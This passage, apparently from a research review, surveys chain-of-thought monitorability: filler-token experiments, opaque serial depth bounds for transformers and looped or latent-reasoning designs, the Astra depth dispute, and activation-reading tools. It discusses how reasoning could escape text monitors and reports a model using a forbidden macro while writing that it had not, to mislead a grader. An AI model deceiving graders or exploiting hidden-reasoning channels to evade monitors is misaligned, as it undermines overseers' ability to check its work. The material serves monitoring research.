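The headline range of 82% to 94% thus depends on the judge for most tasks, and covers only questions that the model answered correctly.

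Several controls tested whether the judge was guessing. When it received the list from a different question, its success rate fell to about 1%. On DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, its success rate fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed everything but the numbers from the lists, which was no better than reading off the top two numbers. It fell to 39% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. The judge therefore needed both the numbers and related words, such as the names of elements. Its successes without the correct numbers probably came from looking up the atomic numbers of elements named in the list, which is still information from the model's internal state. On the equations, where nonsense variable names offer no such clues, the judge added almost nothing.

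Brauer and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks like these, where the intermediate value has a name and the model is not trying to hide it. The logit lens shows only what resembles a token in the vocabulary, so it would miss a calculation carried out in the pattern of attention. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single word, though a good judge might infer it from several related ones. Nobody has shown that the procedure would work on a model trained to disguise its internal state. The procedure also requires full access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders cannot test it on Claude, Gemini or GPT.

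### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda compared 13 models on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in code. Most of the models already did the counting task almost perfectly, so the main comparison covers the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models, without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

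| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

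The result for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic closely matches Greenblatt's, which makes it one of the best-supported findings in this area. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly without filler, so these tasks are too easy to show whether the most capable models use filler.

Baherwani and colleagues give 13 percentage points as the largest gain. They also list a 30-point rise for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but this figure is unreliable. When asked to produce the filler itself, Opus 4.6 instead wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, and the rest were probably for easier problems. They could prevent the written reasoning in Opus 4.5 by starting its answer for it, but this isn't possible with Opus 4.6. Without that precaution, Opus 4.5 would have appeared to score 67% with filler instead of 57%.

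Unlike Greenblatt, they found that the kind of filler could matter a lot. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most with no worked examples in the prompt helped it most with ten. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy collapsed when the filler was animal and colour names, largely because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. A fall in accuracy with filler therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's hidden calculation went wrong.

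In a separate test, filler helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden rule without losing accuracy on its main task. Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor during realistic misbehaviour.

They also tried to strengthen the effect by training Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning for correct answers made the model strongly prefer some kinds of filler. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet after about 30 steps. But the filler gave almost no advantage over answering without it, and none persisted when the researchers tested the trained model. Training on examples of correct answers after filler did not work either. In further experiments, the model wrote out its reasoning on two questions in turn. The researchers rewarded correct answers to the second question and penalized either visible work on it in the reasoning about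 the first, or the share of the text devoted to it. The model learned to get the reward without hiding any work on the second question in its text about the first.

These failures agree with the finding by Pfau and colleagues that filler is hard to learn to use. But they come from one model and a limited set of methods, and other research suggests that filler may need to be introduced earlier in training. Brauer and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which models improved on several tests when trained with special pause tokens from the start, but had mixed results when the tokens were added only at the end.

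### Gains without access to the question

The gains might come from more computation on the question, but inserting tokens also moves the answer further from the question and changes how the model divides its attention. Either change might improve accuracy by itself.

Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B by blocking the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. Those positions then held no information about the problem, so the model could not work on it there. In multiplication without worked examples, the model scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another set of runs, it scored about 42% without filler, 50.4% with ordinary filler and 49.5% when the filler was blocked only from attending to the question. Extra computation on the question at the filler positions cannot explain these gains.

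Brauer and colleagues' results on DeepSeek V3 are still better explained by the dots holding information about the question. The dots contained values specific to each question, and changing those values changed the answers. The donor prompt's answer rose by dozens or hundreds of places, which should not have happened if the dots had helped only by shifting positions or attention.

Even so, the transplants do not prove that extra computation caused the higher accuracy. A participant in the 2023 discussion of Sachan's post had already noted that a model could copy details of the problem into the filler positions and solve it there without benefiting from the extra space. Swapping those positions would then change the answer even though the model could have done the same work elsewhere. This is a real possibility in DeepSeek V3, where attention shifts from the question to the dots.

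The position of the filler provides some further evidence. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when the filler came first and the model could not yet know what to work on. Brauer and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models. This pattern would be expected if the filler allowed extra computation, but filler before the question leaves the distance between question and answer unchanged, so a positional effect could produce the same result.

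The blocking experiments used only Qwen3-235B, whose gains on multiplication were modest. They did not test a gain as large as DeepSeek V3's 30 points on equations. Both explanations may be right, for different models or for different parts of the same gain. A rise in accuracy with filler therefore does not by itself show that a model has reasoned silently about the question, and researchers also need evidence from its internal state.

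## How much reasoning can go unwritten

Filler tokens let a standard transformer do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. This is because of how each layer reads the key-value cache.

### Why the cache adds width but not depth

When layer 2 processes a new token, it can read the keys and values that layer 2 stored for earlier tokens, but not those of layer 3. A layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so information that passes through the cache to a later position also moves up a layer. It therefore cannot pass through the cache from a high layer at one position to a low layer at a later one. The top layer's output never enters the cache because the model uses it only to choose the next token.

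Suppose a model has three layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation. The first of four tokens is a number, and the model must change it by a fixed rule many times over, with no shortcut. If the other three tokens are dots, the model gets no further than step 3:

- At position 1, layers 1, 2 and 3 do steps 1, 2 and 3.
- At position 2, layer 1 has only the original number to work from, so at best it repeats step 1. Layer 2 can take the result of step 1 from the cache and do step 2, and layer 3 can do step 3.
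- Positions 3 and 4 have the same limits.

A three-layer model runs 12 layer computations over four positions, but without writing out intermediate results, its longest chain is three steps. If it writes the result of step 3 as token 2, layer 1 at position 2 can start from that result and do step 4. If it repeats this at each position, it has done 12 steps in a row by the end of position 4, and a reader can see the results of steps 3, 6 and 9.

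*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases part of its case for monitoring on this limit. If a task needs enough steps in sequence, the model has to pass some of them through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where a monitor can read them. The limit guarantees only that the information passes through a token, and a model could in principle write its results in a code a reader can't understand.

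### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, did not simply count layers, because people disagree about what a layer is. They treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the model is then

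$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the model computes with weights $\theta$, $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The size limit (polynomial in the number of weights) rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input.

Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the two remaining sums. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

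To get the opaque depth, someone marks certain points in the computation as readable, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated it by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370+8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
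| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036+10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482+16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each contributes a fixed 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute $151+2\log_2 T$ each, because they add up numbers from all $T$ positions twice. Converting tokens to vectors and back adds another 48:

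$$22\times169+4\times(151+2\log_2 T)+48=4{,}370+8\log_2 T$$

The number of tokens therefore has very little effect on the bound. Padding a 1,000-token prompt with dots to 4,000 tokens would add 16 steps, an increase of less than half a percent.

### Why the figures are not measures of skill

These are upper bounds because each comes from one particular circuit, and a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Finding the shallowest is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released an automatic calculator that gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, 28% more than they calculated by hand. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound for the same model to 1,954. They count any function of two 32-bit values as a single step, which lets them merge several operations into one, and they run more operations in parallel. Figures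 for different models are comparable only if the same method produced them.

Even an exact figure would show only how long a chain of steps the design allows. The bound is calculated from the architecture alone, so it is the same for an untrained model with random weights as for the trained one. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Sheffield and colleagues found that 12,200 steps of depth came from a small calculation that rescales 16 numbers, repeated twice in each of 61 layers. This calculation contains nothing the model learned and could hardly support hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their measure.

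Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. The evidence is thin. Their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had fewer layers (28 compared with 48) and was measured on a much shorter text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite order for Gemma 4. The 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, has a depth bound of 21,235, while the ordinary 31-billion-parameter model has one of 13,750.

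### Designs that allow longer chains

Other architectures let information return to lower layers, or move to later positions, without becoming text. The table shows how depth grows in each design, ignoring constant factors. $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the model's vectors, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The last column applies each design to the example with three layers and four positions, counting only layer computations.

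| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Longest chain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ | 3 |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ | 6 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D)$ | 12 |
| Text diffusion, readable between steps | Depth of one pass | 3 |
| Text diffusion, unreadable between steps | Depth of one pass × number of steps | 3 per step |
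| Persistent opaque memory | No limit from $L$, $T$ or $D$ | No limit |

A recurrent network passes a state from each position to the next within the same layer, so a chain of computation can continue along the text without moving to a higher layer. But not every recurrent model is very deep. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent parallel form that is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

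In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input. Meta's COCONUT is the standard example, and the agents in LatentMAS do the same. With 1,000 such steps, the computation would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. Developers have an obvious reason to try this, since a token from Llama 3's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, while the 8-billion-parameter model's internal vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Writing a token discards nearly all of that, although later positions can still read the earlier layers' cached keys and values.

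A persistent opaque memory stores vectors between requests. If the model can read an old entry, work on it and write back the result, its chain of unwritten reasoning can grow for as long as the service runs. Ordinary prompt caching doesn't lengthen this chain, however long the cache is kept, because the server could recompute a cached prefix from its tokens in a single pass.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before producing each token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so looping is not necessarily worse than adding layers. But the effect on depth also depends on how the model stores its cache. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a variant, proposed for the research model Huginn, in which several passes share the same cache slots.

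Suppose the model makes ten passes per token but has only five cache slots, so pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored. When the next token's first pass reads that slot, it gets the result of six passes instead of one. Each further token can extend the chain by six passes, so 100 tokens allow a chain of about 600, although no token gets more than ten. The written tokens themselves could be filler. This is possible because the cache carries results from later passes back to earlier ones, which never happens between the layers of a standard transformer. A looped model with a separate cache for each pass does not have this problem.

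### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much the result can depend on what counts as readable. It fills a "canvas" of many positions with random tokens, then revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and one extra vector per position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

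Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, calculated a bound on the depth of 608,016 if the extra vectors are opaque, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, and 23,571 if they are readable, which is 1.1 times. The larger bound assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that bound to about a third.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, they removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then checked the remaining tokens in replies to 800 ordinary chat prompts. Even in the first steps, over 85% matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or nearby. Most of the information was therefore guesses about the coming text.

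This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not need an opaque channel for such tasks, but it doesn't rule out that the unmodified model sometimes uses the information the researchers removed. They also found a case where readable intermediate steps mattered but disappeared from the final text. They asked the model to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how Google trained this model, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors of a similar model much harder to read.

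### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues, at the safety organization Redwood Research, reach the opposite verdict on DiffusionGemma and class it as a high-depth model. Their paper, published in November 2026, keeps the basic idea of opaque serial depth but replaces the case-by-case judgment about readability with a rule. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

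- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there during its initial training. Text, code, images and audio all qualify.
- Developers have not added outputs without such a meaning, such as invented tokens or continuous vectors.
- Developers have not altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its internal vectors as text.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through the point, as if a token were one more adjustable internal number.

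DiffusionGemma's vectors fail the second condition because they mix several tokens, and ordinary text never produces such an input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more lenient and would accept these mixtures as readable if the model's training had not changed.

For a standard transformer, the new measure is roughly

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

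where $d$ is the length of the model's vectors, $S$ is the number of tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a maximum of about 128,000 tokens, comes to about 2,600.

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary post-training from the rule, including reinforcement learning and training on another model's answers. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the depth stays the same. They give two reasons for this choice. A company can work out the depth before it trains a model, when changing the design is still cheap, but nobody can know in advance how legible the reasoning will be. And if the measure required legible reasoning, companies might train their models to write clean English that no longer reflected the underlying computation. They therefore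 propose using the measure alongside direct tests of monitoring, which would have to catch the gibberish.

Depth is much lower in current models than in the designs that most worry Sheffield and colleagues. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. The team estimates that depth would grow by about 22% a year if current trends in computing power continued, doubling every three to four years. A full-bandwidth transformer, which other researchers proposed in 2026, would immediately exceed this trend. It produces ordinary text but also passes a continuous internal state from each token to the next, throughout the whole context. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B worked this way, its depth could reach about 64 million ($1{,}954\times32{,}768$). A monitor could still read the text, but the model could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it there.

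### OpenAI's statement about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's response that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts interviewed for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) were less worried about Astra itself but feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

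OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied in a post on X, the original source of OpenAI's claim about Astra's depth. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) dates the post to 2 September, and the LessWrong essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes it at length. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", and that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

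The statement appears to imply that Astra is much shallower than a full-bandwidth transformer. But it gives no figure or method of counting, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders cannot calculate Astra's depth from it. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the rate of growth in depth they estimate for standard transformers, such an increase would normally take three to six years.

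Greenblatt pointed out that the statement would also be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. This is technically possible in at least one small model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, which can use up to 64 loops. It is less clear that a frontier model would benefit. Larger looped models have used only two to four loops, according to the LessWrong essay's literature survey, which an AI model wrote and the essay's author mostly did not check.

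MBaert raised a different objection, that Pachocki did not say whether he was counting depth for one token or for a whole reply. With a shared cache, the depth for one token could be small even if the depth for the whole reply was enormous. To look for signs of this, MBaert gave models long chains of simple calculations and made them answer without written reasoning. Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. When MBaert changed the tasks to block statistical shortcuts, Astra's lead fell to about threefold.

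Astra's striking lead is weak evidence of a shared cache, because Astra may make better use of a similar depth. Some of the tasks also need less depth than they seem to. One revised version uses only swaps, and a model can combine these in pairs and then combine the results, just as a circuit adds eight numbers in three steps. A commenter on the post also noted that other OpenAI statements indicate Astra has no recurrence of this kind, and would border on lies if it did.

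A factor of two may matter more than it sounds. The LessWrong essay cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. The essay's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to help less than new layers. The essay also quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, who asked experts on circuit complexity about such arguments. They told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. On that view, even today's standard transformers have enough depth to weaken the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

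OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but nobody outside the company knows whether looping is the cause. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka disagrees in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to the summary in 机器之心's Chinese edition of the article, he thinks Astra writes less because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out fewer intermediate steps.

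In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found evidence for both explanations in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. Models were better at reasoning without writing out their steps when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, which can be done without changing the design. Some architectural changes also helped.

### Proposals to disclose depth

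Pachocki had himself co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), that paper asked developers to report changes of this kind. A week after the dispute began, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what such reports could contain. Companies would publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes would let outsiders learn of a new design before it reached customers.

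Companies could report a model's depth and still keep most of its architecture secret. Redwood Research suggests that they report it as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. Pachocki's statement already has almost this form, but the model it uses for comparison is secret. An outside evaluator could check the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. Employees would also have a way to report false claims. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitoring, and give evaluators the full results of tests in which a model tries to hide its reasoning.

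Measuring depth alone would miss some hidden communication. If AI agents send one another parts of their key-value caches instead of messages, as in Cache-to-Cache, they can exchange a large amount of unreadable information while the depth hardly rises. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to disclose separately whether their agents share caches or store memories as vectors. For this case, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable text. A thousand agents linked in this way would score about a thousand times as high as one.

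## What text monitors miss and what reading activations adds

Depth bounds limit how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, but they don't show whether the unwritten part matters. The usual worry about text monitors goes like this:

1. Some of the computation that affects a model's answers never appears in its text.
2. A text monitor reads only text.
3. So a text monitor misses some of the computation that affects answers.
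4. So a text monitor misses dangerous reasoning.

The argument is sound through its third line. Brauer and colleagues decoded numbers that DeepSeek V3 had used but never written, and any model does some computation that doesn't appear in its text each time it picks a word. But a monitor can miss most of that computation and still catch misbehavior. If an agent writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test, a monitor can flag it without a record of how the agent chose each word. The fourth line follows only if models can do dangerous reasoning silently and leave too little evidence in the text for a monitor to detect it.

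### Why a model might write down dangerous reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect dangerous reasoning to appear in the text. First, models' limited depth forces them to write out long reasoning, and the gravest harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights to outside computers, probably take long planning. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some models tricked by malicious instructions have written sentences like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

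Text monitoring is more reliable when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a task than when it does so out of habit, because training can change a habit. For instance, a penalty for long reasoning might teach a model to skip the steps a monitor relies on. Nobody knows how many of monitoring's successes so far came from necessity and how many from habit.

The paper also acknowledges several gaps. A model might write out the harmless part of a hard task and do the incriminating part without writing it out. For example, a coding agent could explain how it reorganized a program but never mention why it dropped a security check. Some harmful acts take hardly any reasoning, and as models get better at reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will force them to write their reasoning out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore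 calls for tests of which dangerous tasks models can do without written reasoning. The filler experiments are a start, but they mostly cover arithmetic and recalled facts.

### Measuring what a monitor can predict

In 2025 Guan and colleagues released a set of monitorability tests that several later papers reuse. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses their definition of monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of what a model does. The property can be a step the model took (such as using a certain theorem), a feature of the result (such as cheating on a coding task), or the influence of something in the prompt (such as a hint).

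Guan and colleagues' main score multiplies the share of true cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses this score.

Influence is harder to score, because nobody can see directly why a model gave an answer. Researchers instead ask the same question many times with and without the hint. If $p_1$ is the probability of the hinted answer with the hint and $p_0$ the probability without it, then at least the share

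$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. Suppose the hint raises the probability from 40% to 50%. Then $R$ is 20%, and honest reasoning should credit the hint in at least a fifth of those answers. If it does so in only 5%, the score is 5/20, or 0.25. MonitorBench, a 2026 successor, uses the same ratio, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

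Guan and colleagues found that longer written reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Engels and colleagues ran the tests on DiffusionGemma, which writes less than the matching Gemma model, and found the two similarly monitorable. But they could not score the one public test that depends on misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new model, Beam, matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the tests about reasoning steps and on one about gaming a task.

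### Failures on tasks that need written reasoning

Most known failures of monitoring come from questions that the model could have answered without writing anything. Its reasoning may then just justify an answer it already had. Bürger and colleagues checked whether the failures disappear when the model needs its written reasoning. They separated several senses of "needs":

| What the written reasoning is necessary for | Results of monitoring |
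|---|---|
| Nothing | Failures for steps, results and influences |
| Reaching the answer | Failures for influences |
| Taking the monitored factor into account | Failures for influences |
| A long unbroken stretch of thought about the factor | Near-perfect detection in the one experiment that probably belongs here |

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The experiment included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason for the diagnosis.

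The model might have worked out everything else in writing and considered the patient's sex only at the end, without writing it down. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had produced without knowing the sex, added the sex to the prompt, and held the reasoning and its internal state fixed. When they made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis, the effect of the patient's sex was only about 7% of its normal size (14% for the thyroxine entry). Most of the influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning without appearing in it.

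This is good evidence that small influences can escape a text monitor even on hard tasks. It is much weaker evidence that a model could hide a plot, because the experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to think about something for long enough. A hospital still has reason to worry, since a bias can hurt patients even if nobody planned it.

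*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes between text that lacks the relevant information, text that contains it in a form people can't follow, and clear text that the monitor misreads. Training for monitorability improved results in its experiments, though it is unclear whether the gains would survive further training. A better text monitor can fix only the misreading. If the information isn't in the text, finding it requires looking inside the model.

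### Answers that appear inside before they appear in text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding a model's final answer before it finishes reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they showed the unfinished reasoning to a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer.

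On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance. The table compares how each internal method's accuracy changed during the reasoning with how the monitor's changed. A value near zero means the two improved together.

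| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the argument from necessity very well. GPT-OSS fits it only partly, because over half of its gap remains on the hard questions.

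A lag also differs from concealment, because these models did eventually write their answers. The text was at least partly genuine, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot. The lag matters most for a monitor that has to step in before an agent acts.

Being able to read an answer from a model's activations also doesn't prove that the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) ran a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a probe that read only 64 tokens at a time, and did not find the early answers. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe picked out that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%, so it was mostly detecting what the model was about to write. Because a control test failed, the paper presents this only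 as a description of its data. It does not treat the result as contradicting Boppana and colleagues, who used larger models and a probe that read all the text so far.

### Activations and cached keys and values

Most tools for reading a model's internal state use the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. The server discards this vector and keeps only the keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, storing the vector for every layer would take 262,144 bytes per token, twice as much as the cache, because each vector holds twice as many numbers as one layer's keys and values.

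A tool trained on these vectors therefore can't read a stored cache directly. But recomputing the cache from the weights and the token log also produces the vectors.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | One layer's vectors over a stretch of text | A probability for each answer it was trained to recognize |
| Natural language autoencoder | One vector from a middle or late layer | A few short paragraphs of description |
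| Jacobian lens | One vector from any layer | A ranked list of single tokens |
| Cache readout | Averaged keys and values | A score, such as how likely the answer is to be right |

### Trained probes

Researchers train a probe on labeled examples and test it on examples it has not seen. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on MMLU questions and tested them on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 GPQA questions. Simple linear probes, which look at one token at a time, did little better than chance. The probes that worked learn which positions in the text to weigh most. A probe's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

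Probes can also work where the text is uninformative. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, linear probes from layer 15 onwards on Qwen3-235B's activations over filler text made of animal names predicted the answer to a counting question better than probes on runs without filler.

A probe finds only what someone trained it to find. A probe for deception needs training examples in which people already know the model was deceiving. It may also pick up information the model holds but doesn't use.

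### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for labels. They train two copies of the model together. One turns a vector $h$ into a description in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A description that leaves out something important makes the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ worse, so training favours informative descriptions. The measure of success is

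$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A vector can be rebuilt accurately from a false description, so the researchers also tested the descriptions in other ways. They edited one description, changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and altered the model's state using the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited versions. The model's rhyme changed to match about half the time. Vectors were rebuilt almost as accurately after the descriptions were paraphrased or translated into French, which suggests that the two copies were not using a private code.

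The test most relevant to monitoring checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations at 50 random positions in each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed this suspicion, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote it down. The suspicion also appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same.

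Reading activations does not replace reading the text. In one blackmail evaluation, the text revealed more than the autoencoder did, because the model had written its suspicion in a short passage of a very long response and the 50 sampled positions mostly missed that passage.

During Anthropic's audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the tool found a case closer to real misconduct. The model had been told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line saying it had not. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which did not appear in the text. A careful text monitor could have detected the macro and the false line, but not the motive.

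The main weakness of the descriptions is that they often contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, though their general themes are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring positions. They could check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model was thinking. The describing model might also infer things that the vector doesn't contain.

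Cost is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so covering every position in a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating 5 million tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

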